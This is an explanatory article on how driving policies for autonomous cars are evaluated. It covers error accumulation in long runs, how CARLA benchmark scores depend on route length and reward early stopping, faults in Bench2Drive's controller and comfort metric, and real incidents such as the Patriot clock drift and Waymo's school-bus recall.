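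Action chunking is one of several ways to avoid exponential growth in error. If the expert's recordings spread widely enough over the possible states, plain behaviour cloning works, and the bound on its running error grows only in proportion to run length. A learner that knows how the system responds can rule out policies that would make it unstable. But if the system is unstable without control, the researchers show that no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

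These are worst cases, and errors may grow less in driving. Foster and colleagues' walker also has continuous actions, and its performance did not get worse as runs got longer. Chunking actions may also help, as when a policy plans waypoints and drives the first half second of the plan before planning again. But a car with its steering held fixed doesn't return to its lane, so it lacks the stability that made chunking work in the example.

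Exponential growth is also fairly easy to catch. An error that doubles every few seconds will take the car out of its lane within a minute or so, so a closed-loop test of a few minutes will reveal it if the test includes the disturbance that starts it. The a = 1 policy is harder to catch because its errors grow slowly. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, still counts compounding errors among the main obstacles to using learned policies on real robots, and has developed monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour during operation.

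### Memory, hardware and software

Like the car's position in its lane, a recurrent policy's memory carries over from step to step. This memory is a summary of the past that the policy updates each time it acts. If the policy acts 20 times a second and was trained on eight-second clips, it learned to use a memory that had gone through at most 160 updates. An hour's drive involves 72,000. Over that time, the memory may stay in its usual range or drift to values that never occurred in training. Short runs can't show which will happen, because each one starts with a fresh memory.

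Localisation, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, drifts when it is calculated by adding up small movements. A distance error of 0.1% comes to 15 cm on a 150 m Bench2Drive route and 60 m on a two-hour drive of 60 km. Satellite positioning or known landmarks can correct the estimate, but a long tunnel may have neither. If a simulator gives the policy its exact position, this drift won't appear however long the run is.

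Hardware also changes during a long run. A hot processor may slow down, so that the policy acts on older images. At 90 km/h, a car travels another 2.5 m before reacting if the delay grows by 0.1 seconds. Dirt collects on camera lenses, and brakes and tyres wear. A simulator reproduces these changes only if its developers have modelled them.

Ordinary programming faults can also take hours to cause a failure. A program that fails to release one megabyte of memory a minute, on a computer with two gigabytes free, will run out of memory after about 33 hours.

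A reset clears only some of these problems. Restarting the software empties the policy's memory but doesn't clean the lens. Dirt builds up on the lens until someone cleans it, so a hundred short runs on the same uncleaned car will show the problem as well as one long run would.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

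The computer counted the time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second, then converted it to a fractional number to predict where a target would appear next. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost a little time. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth counted, or 0.0034 seconds an hour. The radar then looked for the target in the wrong place, and the error in position grew with every hour of operation.

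| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts in the search area imply a target speed of about 2,000 m/s. GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 m/s, and at that speed the shifts would be about a sixth smaller. Project officials said the system would lose a target once the search area had shifted by half its width, which GAO estimated would happen after about 20 hours of operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

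The Army had designed the Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours at a time. Restarting it took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so if testers restarted it before each eight-hour test, the target would have been off centre but still inside the search area every time. A long run could have exposed the fault only if the testers had also tracked a fast target near the end. Without a target, the battery could have run for 100 hours with no visible failure.

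Israeli forces had recorded the shift after eight hours of operation, and the Army received their data two weeks before the attack. Army officials wrote a correction but didn't calculate how long a battery could safely run, because they assumed that other users weren't running theirs for eight hours or more. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The project office later ran an endurance test to look for other problems that appear in long runs.

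The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), warned that a Boeing 787 powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current power, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow and shut them all down at once. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off periodically, until its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software instead.

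Regular restarts can be a sensible precaution for driving software too. If an operator restarts every vehicle's software after four hours, the developers don't need to test what happens to its memory and clocks after forty hours. But a restart in traffic doesn't correct the car's position if it has drifted from the middle of its lane.

### Testing for accumulation

If a policy fails in long runs but not in short ones, something may have built up during the long runs, or they may just have covered more distance. A team can check by comparing failure rates early and late in the same runs. Suppose it records 100 hours of driving from the first hour of its endurance runs and 100 hours from the fifth, and sees 3 failures in the first-hour driving and 12 in the fifth-hour driving. If the failure rate were constant, each of the 15 failures would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the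 chance of 12 or more falling in the fifth-hour group would be under 2%. A trend test on the exact failure times can also use the hours in between.

The comparison can mislead if the late hours differ in other ways. For example, a run that starts at noon may reach its fifth hour after dark. Driving the same loop repeatedly and starting runs at different times of day reduce that problem.

When runs end at the first failure, the average failure rate can fall over time even if the rate on each route stays constant, because runs on hard routes tend to end sooner. Suppose half the routes are hard, with one failure an hour, and half are easy, with one in ten hours. The average rate starts at 0.55 an hour. After three hours, most of the runs on hard routes have ended, and the average among the remaining runs is about 0.16. This fall can hide a real increase in the rate on individual routes, so the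 team should compare early and late rates within each type of route.

To check whether something builds up during a long run and causes failures, a team can save the run's complete state at, say, the third hour and start many short runs from it. For comparison, the team starts other short runs at the same place and in the same traffic, but with a freshly reset policy and the car in the middle of its lane. If the runs from the saved state fail more often, something has built up. The team can then look for the cause by resetting one thing at a time. If clearing the policy's memory removes the extra failures, the problem is in the memory. If centring the car removes them, the policy has trouble recovering from its own drift.

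In the lane model, this would distinguish the policies within a minute. If a late start puts the car 0.8 m off centre, the a = 1 policy has a 56% chance of crossing the line in the next minute, compared with about 4 in 10 million when it starts from the middle. The a = 0.99 policy steers back from 0.8 m and practically never crosses. A tester could also place the car at 0.8 m by hand, without a long run, but wouldn't know whether the policy ever reaches that position on its own.

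A team can save only the states that its runs have reached, so a three-hour run can't supply the state of a counter after 248 days. For clocks and counters, the team can set the value directly. A Patriot battery with its clock set to 100 hours would have missed a simulated Scud within minutes of starting the test.

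## How scores change with the length of the route

A policy that scores well on short routes and badly on long ones may have failures that build up as it drives, but the scores alone don't show this, because the driving score falls with length even if the failure rate never changes. Nguyen (2025), in *Addressing the Fundamental Barriers towards End-to-End Driving in Simulation*, reports such a drop for TFv6, a policy that drives from cameras, a laser scanner and radar. In the CARLA simulator, TFv6 scored 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive's 150 m routes, 62 on the 1–2 km routes of Longest6 v2, and 5 on the CARLA 2.0 validation routes, which average 12.4 km and run through a simulated town called Town13.

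### What length alone does to the score

Each infraction multiplies the driving score by a penalty factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* set this factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. Three collisions with vehicles reduce the score to 22% of its value (0.6³), whether they happen within 150 m or over 10 km.

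Suppose infractions occur at random at a constant rate of λ per km, and each multiplies the score by p. The number of infractions on a route of L km then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λL, and the chance of a clean route is exp(−λL). The average penalty factor is the sum of every possible factor pⁿ, weighted by the chance of n infractions:

Σ pⁿ · exp(−λL) · (λL)ⁿ / n! = exp(−λL(1 − p))

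A policy that always finishes its route but hits another vehicle once every 2 km on average (λ = 0.5, p = 0.6) scores 97 on 150 m routes and finishes 93% of them cleanly. At the same collision rate, it scores 74 on 1.5 km routes, with 47% clean, and 14 on 10 km routes, with fewer than 1% clean.

Longer routes also magnify differences between policies. Halving the collision rate would raise the score from 97 to 98.5 on the 150 m routes, but from 14 to 37 on the 10 km routes.

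### Why it can pay to stop early

Because the penalties multiply, a policy can sometimes improve its score by stopping before the end. The expected score after d km of an L km route is 100 · (d/L) · exp(−λ(1 − p)d), which is highest at d = 1/(λ(1 − p)). For the policy above, that is 5 km. On a 10 km route, its expected score would be 18 if it stopped halfway and 14 if it finished.

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) made the same calculation for TF++, a predecessor of TFv6. They estimated that infractions multiplied its score by 0.43 for every kilometre driven, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 km. They stopped the car after 1.5 km, which raised the score on the Town13 routes from 1.1 to 3.7 for a version that had never trained in that town, and from 1.0 to 5.1 for one trained in every town. On routes this long, the difference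 between a score of 1 and a score of 5 may therefore reflect when a car stops rather than how well it drives.

On the leaderboard's secret test routes, the best entry that Zimmerlin and colleagues list scored 6.9, and none completed more than 18.1% of the distance. They conclude that all the good entries were stopping early, whether on purpose or not. To fix this, they propose multiplying route completion by the average penalty per kilometre instead of the total penalty. The example policy would then score 77 (100 × 0.6^0.5) on a route of any length.

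CARLA's developers chose a different remedy. In March 2025 they replaced the multiplied penalties on the public leaderboard, specifically to stop early stopping, and they advise against comparing scores from before and after. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* give the new penalty factor as

1 / (1 + Σ c · n)

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is its weight, such as 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.7 for vehicles and 0.4 for red lights. Suppose a car hits four vehicles at even intervals along a route. Under the old formula it scores 13 if it finishes and 18 if it stops halfway, after two collisions. Under the new one it scores 26 for finishing and 21 for stopping. Length still lowers the score, though. The policy with one collision every 2 km would average 97, 75 and 26 on the three route lengths.

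Not all research papers have adopted the public leaderboard's new scoring formula. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2.0 rules for both Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Longest6 v2 by converting an older benchmark, also runs the 2.0 code unchanged. The Town13 results of Zimmerlin and colleagues predate the new formula.

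The 2.0 rules include a penalty for slow driving that Bench2Drive leaves out. After each quarter of the route, the rules compare the car's speed with that of nearby traffic and multiply the score by a factor as low as 0.7. A slow car can therefore lose up to 76% of its score on a route of any length.

### The same policies at three lengths

A 1.5 km route is about ten times as long as a Bench2Drive route. If a policy loses the same share of its score in every 150 m, its score on the longer route is its Bench2Drive score, as a fraction, raised to the tenth power. TFv6 scores 95 on Bench2Drive, so its predicted score is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 points. The table compares this prediction with the measured scores.

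| Policy | Bench2Drive | Longest6 v2, predicted | Longest6 v2, measured | Town13, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 97 | 74 | 73 | 40 |
| TFv6 | 95 | 60 | 62 | 5 |
| BLUE | 91 | 37 | 36 | – |
| CriticVLA | 88 | 28 | 34 | – |
| CLEAR | 87 | 24 | 40 | – |
| HiP-AD | 87 | 24 | 7 | – |
| SimLingo | 85 | 20 | 13 or 22 | – |
| TF++ | 84 | 18 | 23 | 1 |
| CaRL | 82 | 13 | 64 | – |
| ORION | 78 | 8 | 11 | – |
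| UniAD | 46 | 0 | 5 | 0.2 |

PDM-Lite and CaRL read the true positions of other road users from the simulator, while the rest drive from sensor data. PDM-Lite is a set of hand-written rules that also uses advance information about which hazard is coming, and researchers use it mainly to produce training data. BLUE, CriticVLA, CLEAR, SimLingo and ORION all contain a language model.

Most of the Longest6 v2 scores for sensor-based policies come from *BLUE* and *CLEAR*, and those for PDM-Lite and CaRL come from Jaeger and colleagues. CaRL's Bench2Drive score comes from *Comfortably Stuck*, for which Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) reran eight policies. Zimmerlin and colleagues measured all the Town13 scores except TFv6's.

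Different teams can get very different results for the same policy. *BLUE* reports that SimLingo scores 22 on Longest6 v2 and completes 70% of the distance, while *CLEAR* reports a score of 13 and 20% of the distance. Such a large gap probably reflects a difference in set-up.

### Whether the fall is larger than the formula predicts

For most of the policies, the drop in score from Bench2Drive to Longest6 v2 is close to what a constant failure rate would produce. Eight of the eleven measured scores are within about six points of the prediction, if SimLingo's higher score is the right one. Only HiP-AD's score clearly drops more than predicted.

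The same arithmetic explains a result in *CLEAR*, where none of the earlier policies in the comparison finished any of the 36 Longest6 v2 routes without an infraction. SimLingo finishes only 67% of Bench2Drive's routes cleanly, so its chance of finishing ten in a row cleanly would be about 2% (0.67¹⁰), which is less than one route in 36. CLEAR's own policy finished nine routes cleanly, while the same calculation from its Bench2Drive results gives one. The paper's comparison omits TFv6, which had already reached a higher driving score.

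CLEAR and CaRL, the two policies that most exceed their predictions, were both trained with reinforcement learning. They drove in the simulator during training and received rewards for making progress without infractions, so they practiced recovering from their own errors. Familiar hazards may also have helped them on Longest6 v2. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL on the seven types of hazard in that benchmark, and CLEAR trained on routes from the same generator, while Bench2Drive includes many other types. Unfamiliar hazards may therefore have lowered CaRL's Bench2Drive score of 82, which would make the prediction for Longest6 v2 too low as well.

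The prediction also assumes that every stretch of road is equally hard. Suppose a policy keeps 98% of its score per 150 m on half the routes and 72% on the other half. It averages 85 on 150 m routes, so its predicted score at 1,500 m is 20. Its actual average would be 43, because it still scores 82 on the easy routes.

CARLA benchmarks stage hazards as scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Bench2Drive has one scenario per route, or about seven per km. The Town13 routes have around 100 each, or eight per km, and Longest6 v2 has between 5 and 21 per route. If scenarios cause most infractions, the prediction should use the number of scenarios instead of the distance. With 13 scenarios, the middle of that range, the Longest6 v2 predictions fall to 51 for TFv6 and 11 for TF++, further below the measured scores.

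Zimmerlin and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They cut the long Town13 routes into short ones with a single scenario each and tested on 400 of them. PDM-Lite scored 99 on the short routes and 40 on the whole ones. Multiplying 0.99 across a hundred scenarios would give 37, but the 99 is rounded, and a score of 98.5 would give 22 and 99.5 would give 61. TF++ scored 85 on the short routes and 1.1 on the whole ones, where the same calculation gives almost zero. It completed only half the distance of the whole routes on average, and a run that ends early collects fewer penalties.

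These scores show no sign that policies fail more often as a route goes on, but they don't rule it out. Easier hazards on the longer routes could hide a rising failure rate, and so could the variation between routes. HiP-AD's large drop could come from an accumulating fault or from something in Longest6 v2 that Bench2Drive lacks. To find out, a team would have to compare HiP-AD's infractions in the first and last few hundred metres of the same routes.

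Longer routes do contain situations that short ones lack. CARLA gives a policy its route as a series of target points up to 200 m apart. Nguyen and colleagues found that TF++ sometimes produced unusable plans when the next target point was far away or behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout. When they changed how the network used target points, the score rose by about 7 on Longest6 v2 and by 2 on Bench2Drive. This fault depends on the layout of the route, so it could appear in the first minute of driving.

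Nguyen attributes many failures on long routes to poor navigation information and strict rules. CARLA ends a run as soon as the car is more than 30 m off its route, so a car that safely misses a motorway exit gets no credit for the remaining distance. Even CaRL, which has perfect information about its surroundings, often fails by missing exits. A low score on a long route can therefore be partly due to errors that would only mean a detour for a real passenger.

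### The case for short routes

Bench2Drive uses short routes with one scenario each because its developers consider long routes too hard to reveal much about a policy. Few policies could finish a 7 to 10 km route full of scenarios without an infraction, and because the penalties multiply, they all score near zero. Short routes also show which skill a policy lacks. TF++, for example, succeeds on 83% of the emergency-braking routes but only 40% of those where it has to give way.

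Scores on long routes are also noisy. Zimmerlin and colleagues saw the leaderboard score of an unchanged policy vary by more than a point when the best entry had 6.9. Nguyen and colleagues trained TF++ three times from different random starts. Its scores had a mean of 22.5 and a standard deviation of 4.4 on Longest6 v2, compared with a mean of 83.6 and a standard deviation of only 0.3 on Bench2Drive.

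On a long route, one failure can also cause another. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a case in which TF++ hit a vehicle while turning through dense traffic, and a pedestrian then walked into the stationary car. The score counts two collisions, although the policy made one bad decision. TF++ also has no rear camera, so it can't see emergency vehicles coming up from behind and would lose points on every long route with such a scenario, however well it drove otherwise.

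These are good reasons not to rely on the driving score for long routes, but a team can still drive long routes and count infractions instead. Suppose two policies finish all 20 Town13 routes, one with 1 vehicle collision per km and the other with 1.5. Their driving scores would be about 0.7 and 0.1, which look equally bad. Over the 248 km, they would have about 248 and 372 collisions, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Over Bench2Drive's 33 km, they would have about 33 and 50, which is much weaker evidence that the policies differ.

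Counting per kilometre also makes policies comparable when they drive different distances. On Longest6 v2, BLUE completes 84% of the distance with an average penalty factor of 0.43, while CriticVLA completes 66% with a factor of 0.55. Most of this difference in penalty factor comes from BLUE driving further. On 1.5 km routes, the figures correspond to factors of roughly 0.51 per km driven for BLUE and 0.55 for CriticVLA.

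A team can also count failures per scenario to find the cause of each one. CARLA's results file records where each infraction happened, so engineers can match it to a scenario and treat a chain of collisions as one failure. Twenty complete Town13 routes contain about 2,000 scenarios, compared with 220 in Bench2Drive. If the policy often stops early, scenarios near the end of a route get fewer tests, so the team should divide the number of failures by the number of scenarios the car reached.

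Rates per scenario are also easier to compare between benchmarks than rates per kilometre, because eight staged hazards per km is far more than an ordinary road would have. Short routes are still better for quick checks of a particular skill, but they can miss mistakes whose consequences come late. When TF++ passes roadworks in the oncoming lane, it often fails to move back once the traffic cones leave the camera's view. It then collides with oncoming traffic, but only if the route continues long enough.

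### Faults in the short test

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found problems in Bench2Drive that are unrelated to its length, including one that hides drift. The benchmark's default controller calculates one steering angle from the policy's waypoints and another towards the next target point on the route. It uses the second angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off its planned path. In some scenarios, the controller overrides the policy's steering in more than half of all frames. It can therefore bring a drifting car back to its route even if the policy would never have done so.

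The researchers switched off the override and reran two policies on a ten-route subset. VAD's score stayed at 52, but UniAD's fell from 53 to 20, below the 49 of a car that drove towards the target points at constant speed without using its sensors. Only these two of the eight policies use the default controller, so the override doesn't affect the other six.

The target points were also too far ahead for both policies. During training, the next point was usually about 5 m ahead. In the benchmark, the median distance was 65 m for UniAD and 17 m for VAD. Moving the points closer raised UniAD's score from 20 to 26 and VAD's from 52 to 59. With both corrections, UniAD scores 38 on the full 220 routes and VAD scores 46, which reverses their published ranking, where UniAD scored 46 and VAD scored 42.

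Bench2Drive also reports a comfort score, separate from the driving score, which mainly measures how long a car stands still. The program checks acceleration and turning in one-second segments, and a stationary car passes every check. A moving car almost always fails, partly because the program compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the rates look 57 times too high. UniAD and VAD stood still nearly half the time and had the highest comfort scores. Across the eight policies, comfort and time spent stationary had a correlation of 0.97.

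Correcting the program's errors reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because a stationary car was still credited with a comfortable segment every second. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then scored each route in 100 segments of equal length, and the correlation fell to 0.06. Scoring by time would be a worse problem in longer runs, because a policy that got stuck early would keep collecting comfortable segments until the test ended.

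## Whether the test contains the situations that cause failure

A 150 m route can reveal more about a driving policy's failures than 12 km of empty road if the route contains a hazard the policy can't handle. Calculating the failure rate separately for each situation shows how much more the short route reveals.

### The failure rate as a sum

Suppose a car meets situation number i on average rᵢ times per km, and the policy fails in it with probability pᵢ. The failure rate is the sum over all situations:

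λ = Σ rᵢ · pᵢ

If a car meets a trigger once per 1,000 km on ordinary roads and the policy fails half the time, that trigger adds 0.0005 failures per km. If hazards were only as frequent on Bench2Drive's 33 km as on ordinary roads, the car would have about a 3% chance of meeting the trigger and less than a 2% chance of failing because of it. The team would have to drive about 6,000 km, or 180 times the length of the suite, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

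If the team instead stages the trigger on a single 150 m route, the failure appears half the time. Five such routes have a 97% chance of showing it at least once, so 750 m of staged driving can replace the 6,000 km drive for finding this failure. A test can therefore be short if it contains the trigger, but a team can stage only the triggers that someone has thought of. The 6,000 km drive would also reveal equally frequent triggers that nobody had thought of.

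Staged routes measure how often a policy fails in each situation (pᵢ) but not how often that situation occurs on the road (rᵢ). Suppose a policy fails in 10% of its encounters with cars that cut in, which happen every 20 km, and every time it meets a situation that occurs once in 100,000 km. The second fault looks ten times worse in a suite with equal numbers of both situations, but the first causes 500 times as many failures on the road. To calculate a failure rate from staged results, a team also needs to know rᵢ for ordinary driving.

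### A planner that drives from memory

A test can be full of traffic and still not require the policy to react to it. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) measured how much this matters by removing a planner's view of the test scene.

MemoryDrivoR is an altered version of DrivoR, a planner that condenses its camera images into 64 vectors, proposes several paths and picks the one it scores highest. MemoryDrivoR receives no images of the test scene. Instead, it plans from the vectors that DrivoR's vision network produced on up to ten other drives within 20 m of the same spot. Most of these memories date from weeks before or after the test moment. They can contain the road layout and how busy the place usually is, but not the cars, pedestrians or traffic light states at the test moment. MemoryDrivoR still receives the car's speed and a navigation command, and on NAVSIM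 its acceleration too.

The table compares the two planners with a third version that has neither cameras nor memories. RealEngine and HUGSIM are closed-loop simulators that build realistic images from recorded drives. The tests use different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Cameras | Memories only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1, 4 seconds | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
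| RealEngine, open-loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, extra road users inserted | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM, up to 56 seconds | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM, MemoryDrivoR outscores several planners that have cameras, including DiffusionDrive, which scores 88.0. MemoryDrivoR scores 98.3 for avoiding collisions, compared with 99.0 for DrivoR. The largest gap between the two is in progress, where MemoryDrivoR scores 86.0 and DrivoR scores 90.0.

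The explanation is that a NAVSIM test starts by giving the planner the recorded car's speed and acceleration. If the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner's input includes that braking. The memories also indicate a crosswalk ahead, and continuing to brake is then correct for the next four seconds. Löwens and colleagues found such a braking signal in most of the cases they examined in which MemoryDrivoR stopped at a crosswalk or a red light. MemoryDrivoR also drives more slowly in places that are usually busy, and a slower car meets fewer others in four seconds.

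On Bench2Drive, the car starts each route from a standstill, so the planner cannot infer from its initial speed what a human driver was about to do. MemoryDrivoR finishes only 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. Five of those belong to one scenario, in which a vehicle joins the motorway from a ramp and the planner succeeds by always slowing down before the merge. Removing the cameras lowers the driving score from 64.5 to 28.2 on routes with pedestrians and cyclists, but only from 54.6 to 43.2 on routes that involve merging and changing lanes.

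An appendix plots, against distance travelled, the share of routes on which each planner has not yet hit another road user. The gap between the two planners widens overall with distance. Two different but constant collision rates would also produce a widening gap, so, as with driving scores, this doesn't mean that either planner gets worse along the route.

Bench2Drive differs from NAVSIM in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. The RealEngine results separate the differences better, because they come from the same trained planners and cover a horizon as short as NAVSIM's. Driving in closed loop opens a gap of 16 points between cameras and memories, and inserting extra road users widens it to 26. Memories then do worse than no information, perhaps because they show a road that is usually clear. These figures are rough because they come from 14 scenes and 21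 tests with inserted road users.

HUGSIM's runs last up to fourteen times as long as NAVSIM's, yet the cameras add only 4 points to the score there. HUGSIM's 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes, and Löwens and colleagues conclude that a long test isn't enough if the car has little to react to. The results by difficulty support this. The two planners score within a point of each other on the 45 scenarios graded easy or medium. Most of the gap comes from the 19 graded hard, where DrivoR scores 32.0 and MemoryDrivoR 17.1.

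### Changing one thing at a time

CARLA benchmarks usually test policies on kinds of hazard that appeared in training, so they measure pᵢ only for familiar situations. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of CARLA routes to measure it for unfamiliar ones. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA hazard, and the other changes one thing about that hazard, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The routes average 219 m, so length can't explain a difference in results within a pair.

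Seven learned policies lost 22.8% of their success rate on average when the hazard changed. SimLingo's fell from 79% to 55%, and TF++'s from 79% to 61%. The loss depended on what the new situation required. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined driving score and success rate into one measure for the four policies that did best on the familiar routes. This measure fell by an average of 7% where the car only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unusual, 34% where it had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle, and 54% where it needed a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

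Some failures show what the policies had learned instead of a general idea of an obstacle. TF++ drove into large objects that were clearly visible in its laser scanner's data. PlanT 2.0 reads the exact positions of objects from the simulator. Its score at a roadworks site dropped from perfect to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, apparently because it had learned to change lanes for cones. All four policies crashed into a wall across the road. Most of the walls carried a life-size photograph of a road, but one was plain brick.

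Newer policies do better on both the familiar and the changed routes. Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues (2026) report in *Expand-and-Prune* that the policy BridgeDrive succeeds on 95% of familiar routes and 73% of changed ones. Their method lets BridgeDrive reconsider promising paths from its previous planning step and discard unlikely ones early, which raises the two figures to 98% and 78%. The relative loss is still 20%, close to the average for the seven earlier policies.

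These percentages don't measure changes in the failure rate on real roads, because the pairs don't account for how often each situation occurs. A car might encounter a road blocked by hay bales once in its lifetime, and it might never encounter a wall painted to look like a road.

Fail2Drive compares two versions of a situation, whereas *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) varies one measured factor in small steps to find where a policy's behaviour changes. In the main example, two parked cars leave a gap that narrows in twelve steps from 3.64 m to nothing. The test car is 1.84 m wide, and the researchers count a gap below 2.30 m as blocked, to allow for mirrors and some clearance. For each policy, they estimate the width at which it attempts the gap half the time and the width at which it gets through without contact half the time.

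| Policy | Attempts the gap from | Passes cleanly from | Stops in 12 runs at blocked gaps | Driving score at blocked gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | any width | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | any width | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 |

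At blocked gaps, SimLingo hits the parked cars in all twelve runs but still has the highest driving score, because it gets further along the route than a car that stops. A test can therefore include a situation that causes failure and still give the failing car a higher score. Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, which averages how often the car passes cleanly where it can and how often it stops where it can't. A car that always stops would score 0.50. Averaged over three sets of scenarios, PDM-Lite scores 0.74, TFv6 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26.

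Good behaviour at a blocked gap doesn't carry over to situations where the car must wait for other reasons. Two of the three sets involve a left turn across oncoming traffic. In 29 runs, the gaps between oncoming cars were too short to cross, whether the car was stopped or already rolling. TFv6 waited in 6 of these runs, BridgeDrive in 3, and the other learned policies in none. Even PDM-Lite waited in only 13.

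A policy can fail in easier versions of a situation and succeed in the hardest one. When a vending machine and two waste bins stood beside the road, TFv6 did not drive past them in 20 of 36 runs, including runs in which nothing stuck out into its lane. The only version in which it drove past every time was the one where the objects stuck out furthest. Each version was run only three times, so chance may explain part of this pattern, but a test suite containing only the most extreme version would have missed the problem.

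### Conditions that training held fixed

A situation also includes physical conditions, such as the road surface and the car's state when a manoeuvre begins. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a controller for the J-turn, in which a car reversing at speed spins through 180° and drives off forwards. The controller follows a learned schedule of steering and pedal commands. It begins to steer when the reverse speed reaches one threshold, and begins to straighten up when the change of heading reaches another. Earlier work had reported a success rate of 90.11% on dry asphalt from a single starting state.

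The researchers ran the controller in CARLA under 1,152 combinations of weather, time of day, wait before the manoeuvre, length of the run after it, and the two thresholds. To pass, the car had to turn to within 10° of 180° and have stopped spinning and sliding by the end of the manoeuvre. It passed in 195 trials, or 16.9%.

That figure is a share of the test grid, not a prediction of how often the controller would fail in use. The grid weights every combination equally, which amounts to setting all the rᵢ equal. Six of the twelve threshold settings never produced a pass, and an operator would have no reason to choose them. The controller also never passed when it started half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road. The car was probably still settling on its suspension, a state that may hardly occur outside a simulator. The best threshold setting passed in 56.2% of its trials,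 or 75% without the half-second starts. Even 75% is below 90.11%, but much of the fall to 16.9% comes from settings and starts that might never occur in use.

The grid revealed an interaction that separate tests of each threshold would have missed. Straightening up later helped when the controller began to steer at 10 m/s, but prevented the car from completing the turn when the controller began to steer at 6 m/s.

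The pass criterion also mattered. The test program's built-in score counted any heading within 25° of 180° as a success and kept measuring after the manoeuvre had ended. One setting scored highest, with 54.2% of trials counted as successful, but the car did not complete the turn during the manoeuvre in any of those trials. It typically reached about 158° during the manoeuvre and coasted through the rest afterwards.

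### School buses and emergency scenes

A large fleet encounters situations as often as they naturally occur, including versions that test designers left out. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and stay stopped while its red lights flash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October 2025, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency acted on a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), rather than on test results or crash data.

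School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, later reported that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. Waymo drove about 20 million driverless miles in Austin between the end of 2024 and June 2026, or 1.1 million a month. At that pace, 19 incidents in three and a half months would be about one every 200,000 miles, roughly 10,000 times the length of Bench2Drive. The real rate was probably higher, because the fleet was still growing and the count includes only reported cases.

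Waymo's engineers had thought of school buses, and the cars did respond to them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus would, in certain circumstances, move off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A staged test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have passed this software. To catch the fault, the test had to keep the bus in place and run long enough to see whether the car moved off again.

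A software update may have introduced the fault. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* lists the affected software as versions released from 20 August 2025 onward, but before the 5 November release. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Austin's school district told NHTSA that five of the violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 12 January 2026, a month after the recall. Fixing the forms of a trigger that engineers have seen can leave other forms unfixed.

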